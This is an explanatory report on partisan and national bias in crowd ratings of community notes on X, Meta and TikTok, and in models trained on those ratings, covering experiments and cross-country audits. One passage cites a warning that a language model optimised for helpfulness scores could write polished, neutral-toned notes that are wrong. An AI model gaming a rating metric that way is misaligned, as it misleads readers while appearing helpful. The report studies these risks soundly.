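# Political and Cultural Bias in Crowd Ratings of Helpful Explanations, and in the Moderation Models Trained on Them

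## How crowd ratings of notes become moderation decisions

Community notes are short explanations that volunteers write for social media posts they consider misleading or missing context. Other volunteers rate each proposed note for helpfulness, and a formula combines their ratings to determine whether the public sees it. Twitter, now X, started the practice in 2021 with a pilot called Birdwatch, which it later renamed Community Notes. In the United States in 2025, Meta launched its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok launched one called Footnotes.

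Publishing a note does not remove the post. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's public guide to its program, a post with a note also keeps its full reach. TikTok's notes don't affect a video's ranking either, The Express Tribune reported. By contrast, the fact-checking program that Meta ended in the US cut the distribution of posts rated "false," as Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. The moderation decision here is therefore only whether to show an explanation. It still matters because Meta removes false posts only in a few cases, such as when they risk imminent physical harm. For most other falsehoods on its US platforms, a note is the main response.

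The ratings also serve as training data. Researchers train models on X's public record to predict which notes people will find helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include X staff, proposed using such predictions to teach language models to write notes. If political or cultural groups rate a note partly by which side it favours, models trained on their ratings can acquire the same slant.

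### One note, from request to training data

In a hypothetical example, a post three days before a local election says, "County officials threw out 9,000 mail ballots last night." Some readers doubt it and use a menu option to request a note. The platform then shows the post to contributors, who are volunteers who write and rate notes. One of them writes, "The county received 9,000 mail ballots last night. It has rejected 310 this month, most for missing signatures," and links to the county election office. On Meta's platforms, a note can be up to 500 characters long, must link to a source and does not show its author's name.

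The note first goes into a feed where other contributors rate it, and ordinary readers cannot see it yet. On X, raters choose Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Meta offers only "helpful" and "not helpful". Raters can also tick reasons for their rating, and X lists eight for helpful notes and ten for unhelpful ones. One rater marks the ballot note Helpful and ticks that it is clear and addresses the claim. Another marks it Not Helpful and ticks that no note is needed, because they think the post was obviously just venting. A third also chooses Not Helpful, but ticks the box for opinion, speculation or bias.

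Suppose 100 contributors rate the note. Sixty of them have a history of rating notes alike, and 57 of those 60 choose Helpful. The other 40 usually disagree with that group, and only 8 of them choose Helpful. A majority rule, which goes by the share of raters who call a note helpful, would publish the note with 65 percent approval.

X, Meta and TikTok instead use a bridging rule, which gives higher scores to notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. X's software estimates how much of a note's approval comes from lenient raters and from shared viewpoints, and scores the note on what remains. In an explanation quoted by Social Media Today, X says it infers those viewpoints only from past ratings, not from demographics, follows or posts. Under this rule, the ballot note would probably get the status Needs More Ratings, which means undecided, and readers would not see it. A few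 more Helpful ratings among the forty could still change that.

The choice of rule also affects what enters the training data. In *CommunityNotes*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) used X's data releases from 2021 to 2024 to build a dataset for predicting helpfulness. They ran X's own algorithm to compute each note's status and removed every undecided note. The remaining notes covered 104,966 posts. The ballot note would have been removed, but under a majority rule the same text and the same hundred ratings would have entered the data as an example of a helpful note. A model trained on statuses therefore learns from the platform's rule as well as from the raters.

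### Where the systems run and who can inspect them

X has the longest record of crowd-rated notes. Social Media Today reports that it has passed one million contributors, and The Express Tribune reported that its public dataset held 1.76 million notes by July 2025. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a publication rate of only 8.3 percent for the four years to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Mündges puts the rate at around 10 percent and adds that eight AI accounts wrote half of the notes visible on X in early May 2026.

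Meta's program has grown quickly. In September 2025 the company counted about 70,000 contributors, who had written 15,000 notes, and it had published about 6 percent of them. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The two note counts probably measure different things, since Mündges reads the 50,000 as notes published, not notes written. Other figures support that reading. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis reports a Meta spokesperson's average of 240 published notes a day and a collection of 6,519 published notes from the month before the November 2026 midterms. If the 50,000 were notes written, and Meta still published 6 percent, it would have published only about 3,000 notes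 since the program began, fewer than Mantzarlis collected for that one month.

Meta shows notes to the public only in the United States. Since September 2026 it has been testing the system in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, where people can sign up as contributors but the public sees no notes and professional fact-checking continues. TikTok launched Footnotes for some 170 million US users in July 2025, with nearly 80,000 contributors. Hale (2025) reported that TikTok kept its own moderation team and describes the notes as an addition to that team's work.

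Of the three companies, only X publishes its ratings, along with the notes and its algorithm's code. Meta funds an Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* reported in March 2026 that Meta had told it of plans to release data on par with X's, including the ratings for each note. In November, Mantzarlis found only a dashboard linking to 40-odd helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Truong and colleagues wanted to test how well the rating systems work with biased raters. They got no data from Meta or TikTok and fed simulated ratings into X's code.

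This limits what anyone can say about the newer systems. A dashboard of successful notes leaves out the people who voted against them and all the notes that failed. Outside auditors need public individual ratings to check whether Democrats and Republicans, or speakers of different languages, rate the same note differently, so most of the direct evidence comes from X. That evidence may also apply to Meta and TikTok, which adopted the same core algorithm, according to Truong and colleagues. But Meta's raters are different people, and they choose between two answers instead of X's three. It would be a mistake to treat X's numbers as measurements of the other two platforms.

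### Helpful is not the same as true

Raters vote on whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, and they can tick reasons for their rating. In Xing and colleagues' data, the most common reasons for a Helpful rating are that the note is clear, gives important context and addresses the post's claim. Common reasons for Not Helpful include missing key points, opinion or bias, and the view that the post needed no note. A rater who thinks a note is accurate can still tick that last reason in good faith. X does not clearly define these reasons, as Xing and colleagues point out, so two raters who tick the same one may mean different things.

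Notes can also pass without correcting anything. Mantzarlis found that many of the notes Meta published before the midterms offered opinions or unnecessary context. Poynter (2025) noted that Community Notes does not measure accuracy, only whether people with various perspectives found a note helpful. Li and colleagues warn that a language model that learns to maximize helpfulness scores could become good at writing notes that are polished and neutral in tone but wrong.

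The ratings can still be some guide to accuracy. Truong and colleagues cite early research in which community fact-checkers performed nearly as well as professionals. But how closely ratings track accuracy has to be measured in each setting, and the Oversight Board describes the idea that consensus can approximate accuracy as an assumption of the design. The Board adds that "helpful" may mean different things in different places, and that its meaning may change again when a platform translates it. A difference between two countries' ratings could therefore come partly from how raters understand the word.

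Crowds also choose different posts to correct than professional fact-checkers do. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found a corrective note on 3.0 percent of them, compared with 20.5 percent for X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under fact-checking. Both can be true, because volunteers may be annotating posts that AFP did not check.

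### Three findings that people call bias

People use the word "bias" for three different findings about such a system, and each needs its own evidence.

Groups disagree when they give the same note different ratings. The ratings alone are enough to show this if we can tell the groups apart. In the example, 95 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other found the ballot note helpful.

Rater bias means that a group's ratings depend on whom a note favours or offends, beyond what the note's accuracy and clarity explain. To show this bias, a researcher needs an independent judgment of the notes, such as one from fact-checkers, or an experiment that changes whom a note favours while keeping its quality the same.

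A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups of users, such as more published notes on one party's posts than on the other's. Counting outcomes is enough to show a disparity, but explaining it requires other evidence, especially an estimate of how often each group posts misleading things.

Disagreement does not prove rater bias, because the groups may differ in what they know or in how much context they think a post needs. Even when bias contributes to the gap between 95 and 20 percent, the gap does not show which group is biased. The forty may be protecting an ally, or the sixty may be inclined to rate any note against that politician as helpful and happen to be right this time. Rater bias can also exist without disagreement. If all the raters came from one country, those of every party might mark down an accurate note that corrects a flattering national myth, and an analyst who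 looked only for partisan gaps would miss this bias.

Rater bias is just as hard to infer from the number of notes each party receives. Suppose party A's supporters write 100 misleading posts and party B's write 50. If unbiased raters get notes onto half of each, party A receives 50 notes and party B receives 25. If the raters are instead more lenient toward party A, so that notes reach 30 percent of its supporters' misleading posts and 60 percent of party B's, each party receives 30 notes despite the bias.

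Research papers do not always distinguish these meanings. Truong and colleagues use "bias" for the number that X's algorithm infers for each rater, called the rater factor here. The algorithm derives it from patterns of agreement, without any information about which notes were accurate. A rater with a large factor therefore disagrees with others in a consistent way, but could still be the most accurate rater in the pool.

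### Where bias can enter

There are six points at which a slant can get into the process, and the ballot note passes through all of them.

1. Who rates. Contributors volunteer. Meta requires them to be over 18, with an account in good standing that is more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor login, and it counts their ratings only once they have submitted ten. None of these conditions balances the pool by party, language or region.

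2. What they choose to rate. Contributors can skip any note, and may prefer topics that suit their politics. If the forty sceptics never open the ballot note, the bridging rule has little cross-group agreement to find. Meta's feed may also give more prominence to notes that already have agreement, so early raters can affect who sees a note next.

3. How they judge. A rater may mark the note down because it embarrasses an ally, and tick "missing key points" as the reason.

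4. How the platform combines the ratings. The same hundred verdicts lead to publication under a majority rule and probably to silence under a bridging rule.

5. What a model learns. If notes about ballots seldom reached Helpful status in the past, a model trained on those statuses may give low scores to new notes on the subject, including accurate ones.

6. How people use the model's score. A low score that moves a note down the rating feed costs it time. A low score that blocks the note before anyone rates it leaves no human verdicts behind, and so nothing with which an auditor could check whether the model was wrong.

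## Testing whether political groups judge the same notes differently

In the ballot example, 95 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other found the note helpful. Politics may explain the whole gap, or part of it may have other causes. One group may rate every note more strictly, or only its angriest members may have opened this one. To separate these explanations, an auditor needs to know each rater's political leaning, have both groups rate the same notes, and then adjust for each group's overall strictness and for which members chose to open each note.

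### How the test works

The simplest way to learn a rater's leaning is to ask. Outside auditors cannot easily survey a platform's contributors, so in practice they have to recruit people for a study. An auditor can also infer leaning from the accounts a person follows, since someone who follows mostly Republican politicians probably leans Republican. This needs the platform's help, because contributors use aliases that X's public data do not link to their accounts. Twitter supplied that link to researchers for the 2021 Birdwatch pilot. Even then, Martel, Allen and colleagues could place only about 3,400 of the pilot's 4,025 participants on a left-right scale in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*. The remaining option is to infer leaning from past ratings, which X's public data allow for anyone who has rated enough notes, but this method is partly circular.

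Once both groups have rated the same notes, a simple equation shows what the auditor has to separate:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's appeal + β × match

Leniency is how much more generous a rater is than other raters across all notes. Appeal is how much better than average a note does with everyone. The match is +1 when the note helps the rater's side, −1 when it hurts that side, and 0 when it does neither. β measures how much verdicts depend on which side a note helps. If the forty sceptics in the ballot example also gave 20 percent approval to notes about fake shark photos, they would simply be strict, and β could be zero. The test therefore needs notes that favour each side and some that favour neither.

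The equation does not account for people choosing which notes to rate, and those who open a note may not be typical of their group. Comparing only notes that both groups rated removes differences between the notes, but the people who chose to rate them may still be atypical. Random assignment solves this problem because the auditor decides who sees which note and records every refusal to rate.

### When the groups come from the ratings themselves

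The rater factor gives researchers a convenient way to group raters by viewpoint. It is each rater's position on the line that X's software infers from past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), for example, used it when comparing notes by language models with notes by people. But if an auditor groups raters by how they rate, differences between the groups' ratings will partly result from how the groups were defined.

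If 100 people rate 20 notes by tossing coins, software that sorts raters into two groups by how similar their ratings are will still find some pattern. The groups will disagree about those 20 notes because the software chose the groups to differ on them, but the disagreement will disappear on a 21st note. Researchers can avoid this error by inferring each rater's position from one set of notes and testing for disagreement on another. This matters most for new raters, because one rating can move the inferred position of someone who has rated ten notes but barely moves that of someone who has rated a thousand.

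If the groups also disagree on new notes, the disagreement is real, but it may not be about party. They might differ over whether jokes deserve notes. Interpreting the line of disagreement requires outside information. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared it with measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it largely follows left and right. However, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely independent line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Two raters can vote for the same party and still disagree about a note that cites a public health agency. An auditor who wants to make claims about Democrats and Republicans is better off using raters' self-reports or the accounts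 they follow.

### What the Birdwatch pilot found

Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) had that kind of information. For *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, they analysed notes and ratings from the Birdwatch pilot, using data that Twitter provided. Their central finding was that context, above all the party of the people involved, predicted ratings much better than the content of the notes did. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives the share of ratings that were favourable:

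| | Notes written by Democrats | Notes written by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% helpful | 43.3% helpful |
| Republican raters | 25.9% helpful | 87.1% helpful |

Leniency cannot produce this pattern, because a lenient group would give higher ratings in both columns. With both columns weighted equally, Democrats approved 63 percent of notes and Republicans 57 percent, so the two groups differ little in overall leniency. Democrats were 40 percentage points more likely to approve a note from their own side than one from the other side, and Republicans were 61 points more likely. The average gap is about 50 points. If the writer's party stands in for whom the note helps, β is about half that, or 25 points, because the match value is −1 for the other side's notes and +1 for one's own.

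The raters were volunteers who chose which notes to rate, which could still have enlarged these gaps. Democrats, for example, may have opened the weakest Republican notes to vote them down. The same people were selective about which posts to check. MIT Sloan reports that Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and that Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's as a Republican's. The supply of posts may also differ by party, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* reports an imbalance on X that it does not attribute to rater bias. Choice alone seems unlikely to explain a 57-point difference between the parties on Democrats' notes and a 44-point difference in the other direction on Republicans', but the true effect of reading the same text could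 be much smaller than 50 points.

The finding about prediction needs similar caution because it depends on how well the researchers measured the notes' content. A model that includes a note's vocabulary but not whether its argument is sound will make content look less important than it is.

The team also asked professional fact-checkers to judge 57 tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading in 49 cases (86 percent). Participants were therefore not just attacking whatever the other side posted. But the sample is small, and agreement from a single fact-checker is weak confirmation. The fact-checkers also judged the tweets, not the notes or the ratings, so this check would miss a rater who rejected an accurate note about one of those 49 tweets.

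### What happens when raters cannot choose their notes

An experiment by Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, comes closer to the full test, although it was designed to study whether people write better notes together and whether it hurts to know a co-writer's party. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The writers reported their party on a ten-point scale. Each wrote a note alone about one of 40 political posts, half of them favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans, and then revised it with a partner in a chat. In half of the design, the overt condition, nicknames such as "Democrat 1" revealed the partner's party, while the covert condition used neutral nicknames.

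A separate group of 1,610 people, split evenly between self-reported Democrats and Republicans, rated the notes from 0 to 10. Each rater saw one post with ten notes and did not choose which notes to rate. Three PhD students from outside the United States served as experts and also scored every note.

Knowing the partner's party nearly eliminated the benefit of working together. Experts rated joint notes 0.76 points higher than the writers' individual notes in the covert condition, but only 0.16 points higher in the overt condition, where nicknames revealed the partner's party. Among Democratic raters, the gain fell from 0.45 to −0.05, and among Republican raters it fell from 0.54 to −0.04. All the writers worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but it cannot easily explain why the gain depended on the nicknames.

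The researchers showed party labels only to co-writers, so the experiment did not test whether raters mark a note down when they know who wrote it. It does show that raters from both parties can recognise the same difference in quality, since their scores moved in the same direction as the experts'.

The most useful numbers on rater bias are in the supplement, which gives each party's average score for the same sets of notes. Its column headings for individual and joint notes appear to be swapped, because the scores below are under the heading for individual notes but average out to the paper's overall results for joint notes.

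| Post favours | Writers of the joint note | Democratic raters | Republican raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Two Democrats | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Democrats | One of each | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Democrats | Two Republicans | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Republicans | Two Democrats | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Republicans | One of each | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Republicans | Two Republicans | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

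On posts that favour Democrats, the experts rated notes by pairs of Republicans about as highly as notes by pairs of Democrats, and Republican raters agreed. Democratic raters scored the Republicans' notes a point lower. On posts that favour Republicans, the experts preferred the Democrats' notes by 0.8 points and Democratic raters preferred them by 1.4, while Republican raters saw almost no difference. Both groups of raters therefore differed from the experts in favour of their own party. Each row is based on only 32 to 39 notes with about five raters from each party, and the experts were three students, who could be wrong themselves, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

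The differences are also modest. The largest gap between the parties in any row is 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. That isn't directly comparable with the pilot's percentages, but the disagreement looks much milder. The raters in the experiment had not volunteered to police political posts, did not choose their notes, and worked through a checklist on context, fairness, relevance, readability and sources before giving a score. Any of these could have made their judgements less partisan, and platforms could also assign notes to raters and require a checklist.

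In an exploratory analysis of crowd workers judging whether political statements were true, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that the workers' political affiliation affected their errors (p = 0.232), or that sharing the speaker's affiliation did. Those workers judged statements instead of notes, and some of the parties may have been unfamiliar to them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every crowd behaves like Birdwatch's volunteers.

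### Notes that cite left- and right-leaning sources

If raters react to whom a note favours, they may also react to the outlets it cites. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings on X from October 2022 to June 2023. Solovev and Pröllochs took the political leaning of each cited website from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, and could rate the sources in about 21,300 notes. Their model controlled for the note's length, complexity and tone, and for features of the post such as its author's follower count and whether it was political.

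Citing a politically biased source lowered the odds of a helpful vote by 3.8 percent if the source leaned left and 1.5 percent if it leaned right. A note that would otherwise get 65 percent approval would get about 64.1 percent with a left-leaning source and about 64.7 percent with a right-leaning one. By comparison, adding any link to an outside source more than doubled the odds of a helpful vote.

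Solovev and Pröllochs read the result as encouraging, because raters seem to punish one-sidedness on both sides. But the study pools all ratings and does not measure the raters' leanings, so partisan rating could explain the data equally well. For example, suppose 60 percent of raters lean right and 40 percent lean left, and each side lowers its approval by five points for the other side's sources but never penalises its own. Left-leaning sources would lose three points overall and right-leaning sources two. The totals would suggest that the crowd dislikes bias of any kind, even though every rater is partisan.

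The difference between left and right could also come from how people use the sources. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma, 2024) found that note writers more often cite left-leaning sources to support a post and centrist ones to refute it. Raters may find a note unnecessary if it says a post is accurate, whatever it cites. Solovev and Pröllochs's main model does not control for whether a note supports or disputes the post, though their results held when they checked the sources' record of factual reporting. Their study therefore shows that a source's leaning has a small effect on the total across raters, but not which raters cause it.

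### Different knowledge, and motives that find real errors

One reply to this evidence is that people with different knowledge should rate notes differently. Suppose one rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the county threw out 9,000 ballots, and another puts it at 10 percent. Both believe that a note disputing the claim is four times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the first rater's estimate falls to 27 percent and the second's to 3 percent. Both give the note the same weight, but the first still has real doubts and may honestly tick that the note misses key points.

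Prior beliefs like these often follow party lines, because Democrats and Republicans read different news and trust different people. In that case β will be positive even though nobody is rating out of loyalty. The usual explanation for partisan ratings is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one would like its conclusion to be true. We can't tell from ratings alone whether they reflect motivated reasoning or different prior beliefs.

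Martel and colleagues argue instead that even if people have partisan motives, those motives may lead them to find real errors. In a survey in late 2022, they showed 2,380 Americans a feed of 80 headlines, 30 of them false, and asked them to flag any false ones and explain why. The researchers scored each person's political motivation from their dislike of the other party, the extremity of their views and their political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, with 77 percent on false headlines, while the less motivated half wrote 5,305, with 61.5 percent on false headlines. The more motivated people targeted the other side more, but they were also better at identifying false headlines.

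The team found part of this pattern on Birdwatch. Two fact-checkers judged 461 tweets that participants had flagged, and 79.4 percent of the participants' notes agreed with them. Participants with more extreme politics wrote twice as many notes on these tweets as moderates did and were right about as often (78.9 against 79.1 percent). A newer version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, also argues on theoretical grounds that politically motivated people may often be more accurate.

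This is good evidence against excluding partisans from such programs, but it does not show that they rate fairly. The survey's motivation score includes political knowledge, which may account for some of the accuracy. The team found similar results for each component of the score on its own, but people who know more about politics also tend to have stronger views. The study is observational, as its authors acknowledge, and did not test the effect of changing participants' motives. On Birdwatch, the researchers sampled only tweets that somebody had flagged, so they could not count the false tweets that people left alone because an ally had posted them.

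Flagging a post and rating a note are different tasks. When Democrats look for errors in Republican posts and Republicans do the reverse, each side can catch what the other ignores. Rand, one of the researchers, described this as the two sides policing each other. But a bridging rule also requires approval from people on the side that the note embarrasses. The motive that leads people to check their opponents' posts carefully can also lead them to reject accurate notes about their own side. Nobody has shown that partisans are as discerning when they rate those notes as when they flag opponents' posts.

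### A design that would tell the explanations apart

An experimenter can separate knowledge from motive by changing which party a note helps while keeping the evidence the same. The false claim in the ballot post comes from a Democratic official in one version and a Republican official in the other. The notes are identical except for the party name, and the experimenter randomly assigns each rater one version. Before showing the note, the experimenter asks how likely the claim is to be true. Among raters who gave the same answer, the effect of swapping the party should largely disappear if prior beliefs explain the ratings, but remain if raters are protecting their side.

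It helps to test people on unfamiliar topics. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* describes an experiment in which Americans read false information about a novel vaccine. Some then read a correction that the researchers attributed at random to Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation had about the same effect on both parties, but the correction worked only when it was attributed to leaders of the reader's own party. In *Source Matters?*, Wang and Feldman (2025) found a weaker effect, as most people paid little attention to who had issued a correction on Twitter. A friendly source did not make the correction more persuasive, but an unfriendly one made it less persuasive, especially for Democrats.

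Even a swapped label leaves a loophole, because a label can carry information. A rater who believes that Republican officials lie more often than Democratic ones has a reason, right or wrong, to treat the two versions differently. The economist Michael Thaler found a way around this in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), which gives people messages from which a perfectly rational reader could learn nothing about the source. Applied to the ballot example, it would work as follows:

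1. The rater guesses how many ballots the county rejected, choosing a number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Say the rater answers 500.
2. The rater sees a message that the true number is higher than 500, or that it is lower. The message comes either from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always lies, and the rater does not know which.
3. The rater estimates the chance that the message came from the truthful source.

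The rater considers "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true. A truthful source and a lying source would therefore each say "higher" half the time, so the message doesn't help the rater tell which source sent it. A rater who only applies their prior beliefs should trust both messages equally. If members of one party consistently trust "higher" and members of the other trust "lower", their judgments are biased toward the answer they prefer.

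Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models this as a sum. On a log-odds scale, a person's final belief is their prior belief, plus the weight of the evidence, plus φ times the pull of what they would like to believe. For a purely rational person, φ is zero. The design gives the evidence zero weight, so any change in belief must come from the last term.

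Thaler's design gives a clear result, but its task is not much like rating community notes. Participants judge a one-line message about a number, and the method measures trust in a claim, not helpfulness. An auditor would do best to run both designs on the same people. If those who favor their own side in Thaler's task are also the ones who change their ratings when the party name changes, motivated reasoning becomes the better explanation for the ratings too.

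The swapped-note experiment would be more informative with two additions. First, it could ask about slant separately from helpfulness. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) had raters score each note's helpfulness from 0 to 10 and then, on a nine-point scale, how far it favoured Democrats or Republicans. If raters from both parties agree that a note is neutral but those from one party still mark it down, a complaint about its tone doesn't explain the lower score well. Second, the experiment could include notes that the experimenter knows to be wrong, some helping each party. Without them, a rater who approves every note against the other side looks just as accurate as one who checks the sources.

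The experiment also has to be large enough to detect small differences. To reliably detect a difference between 50 and 55 percent approval, an auditor needs about 1,600 independent ratings of each version from each party. A few dozen would be enough to detect a gap as big as the one in the Birdwatch pilot. On a live platform, invented posts would mislead the volunteers, so the auditor would need pairs of real posts, such as ones in which politicians from both parties misquote the same statistic. The platform would then assign the notes on those posts to contributors at random.

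## Testing for cultural and national differences among raters

Most of the evidence on party differences comes from the United States, so it cannot reveal a bias that Americans of both parties share, such as hostility to notes that correct a flattering national myth. To find such a bias, an auditor needs people from other countries to rate the same notes.

### Why culture is harder to test than party

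The main obstacle is language. Raters can only judge notes they can read, so a note in Japanese gets most of its ratings from people in Japan. Suppose Japanese raters approve 70 percent of Japanese notes and Greek raters approve 50 percent of Greek ones. The Greek raters may be stricter, or the Greek notes may be worse. Collecting more ratings won't distinguish between these explanations as long as each group rates only notes in its own language.

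The pools overlap a little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 59.6 percent of the people who had rated at least one Japanese note on X had also rated at least one US note, but only 7.3 percent of those who had rated a US note had also rated a Japanese one. US notes are therefore the most likely to have ratings from several countries. But a single rating is enough to count toward these figures, so the number of notes with many ratings from each of two countries could be much smaller than this overlap implies.

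Auditors also don't know where the raters live, because X publishes no demographic data about them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to guess each rater's country from the notes. They counted a note as Japanese, for example, if it was in Japanese and cited a Japanese news outlet or a website ending in .jp. Rules like this left 71.2 percent of notes without a country. The researchers then assigned each rater to the country whose notes that person rated most, assigned the remaining notes to countries based on who had rated them, and repeated the process. In the European Union, their contributor counts by country correlated at 0.82 with X's official user counts, so the method seems good enough for estimating how many contributors each country has.

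Assigning raters to countries by the notes they rate is less suitable for testing national bias. A Canadian who mostly rates notes about US politics would count as American, so a comparison of the two countries would misclassify raters who focus on the other country's politics. Country is also a crude measure of culture, since it groups Flemish and French-speaking Belgians together.

### What publication rates by language can tell us

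Even without shared notes, researchers can compare how often notes in each language get published. In Xing and colleagues' dataset of decided notes, 57.3 percent are in English, 10.5 percent in Japanese and 9.9 percent in Spanish. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) report in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each had no note with Helpful status. Among the fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes, Polish had the lowest share of Helpful notes (5.83 percent), followed by Dutch (6.86 percent).

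Low rates like these could come from strict raters, divided raters, or a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos tried to remove the effect of the shortage. They grouped notes by number of ratings, then calculated what each language's publication rate would be if its notes had the same mix of rating counts as notes worldwide.

| Notes in | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
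|---|---|---|
| All languages | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Korean | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| Arabic | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Japanese | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 13.4% |
| Greek | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 8.4% | 9.3% |

Greek notes receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, which accounts for most of their disadvantage. X also runs separate scoring models for some regions and languages, but it did not use them to decide any of the 149 Greek notes it had published. Only Hindi notes stay below the world rate after adjusting for the number of ratings, which could reflect stricter raters, more divisive topics or weaker notes. India also joined the program late, in April 2024, about a year after Japan.

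Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge a weakness in the adjustment. Notes get more ratings after they are published, so the number of ratings is partly a result of publication. They also identified languages by script and accents, so Spanish mostly ended up in the Portuguese group and has no figure of its own.

Rates by country vary just as widely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 29.0 percent of the posts with proposed notes in Turkey ended up with a Helpful one, compared with 11.1 percent in Argentina. This difference doesn't show whether a Turkish rater and an Argentine rater would disagree about the same note.

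### Does X's axis match politics in thirteen countries?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's main study asked something narrower. X developed its single line of disagreement in the United States, and they wanted to know whether it also matches the political divide in other countries. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took all the notes X had released up to 1 March 2025, which came to 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings from 1.15 million contributors. Like X, they dropped notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
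2. They fitted X's core model to the ratings from all countries together. This gave every note and every rater a position on the line.
3. Separately, they collected the followers of members of parliament in 23 countries. They kept accounts that followed at least three of these politicians, and placed accounts close together if they followed the same ones. The direction that best explains who follows whom is the country's main divide.
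4. They used the Global Party Survey, in which experts score political parties, to add two scales to this map. One runs from left to right. The other measures hostility to elites and institutions.
5. They checked whether an account's political position predicted which side of X's line the notes on its posts fell on. Thirteen countries had at least 1,000 such accounts.

The last comparison uses post authors rather than note raters, because X does not link contributors to their accounts. The reasoning is that left-leaning raters tend to approve notes on right-leaning posts and vice versa, so a post's author indicates which side likes the note. This works very well in the United States, where 95.0 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line and 94.6 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

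Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the match with the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that political positions correctly order two accounts, one whose notes fall mostly on the positive side of X's line and one whose notes fall mostly on the negative side. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Each country's main divide had an average AUC of about 0.81, so it ordered roughly four out of five such pairs correctly.

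The figures for seven of the countries show how much the content of that divide varies:

| Country | Main divide | Left–right | Anti-elite | Both scales together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mexico | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
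| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti single out Japan and Brazil as places where X's line involves attitudes to elites as well as left and right. The evidence for Brazil is modest. The anti-elite scale alone predicts barely better than guessing there, but adding it to the left–right scale raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77. In Japan, the anti-elite scale predicts almost as well as left–right but adds nothing to it, probably because the two scales overlap there. Argentina is a much clearer case, since hostility to elites predicts the side of a note far better than left–right does. The four figures for the United States are identical, probably because the two scales become the same line when there are only two parties to score.

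Brazil's main divide also predicts better than both scales combined (0.83 against 0.77). So something else that shapes which politicians Brazilians follow seems to affect their notes too. The study did not measure what it is, though religion and region are obvious guesses.

X's line also points the same way in all thirteen countries, with notes on right-leaning posts on one side and notes on left-leaning posts on the other. The model doesn't require this consistency, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to people whose ratings link the national pools because they rate notes from more than one country.

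This is good evidence that X's rule responds to real political divisions outside the United States, but much weaker evidence that it handles cultural divisions. The study derived each country's main divide from who follows which politicians. If a cultural division cuts across parties, both X's line and the benchmark could miss it, and the AUC would still be high. The sample also leaves out people who don't follow politicians. It includes no African country, because Nigeria and South Africa had too few usable accounts. India is also missing, because it was not among the original 23 countries.

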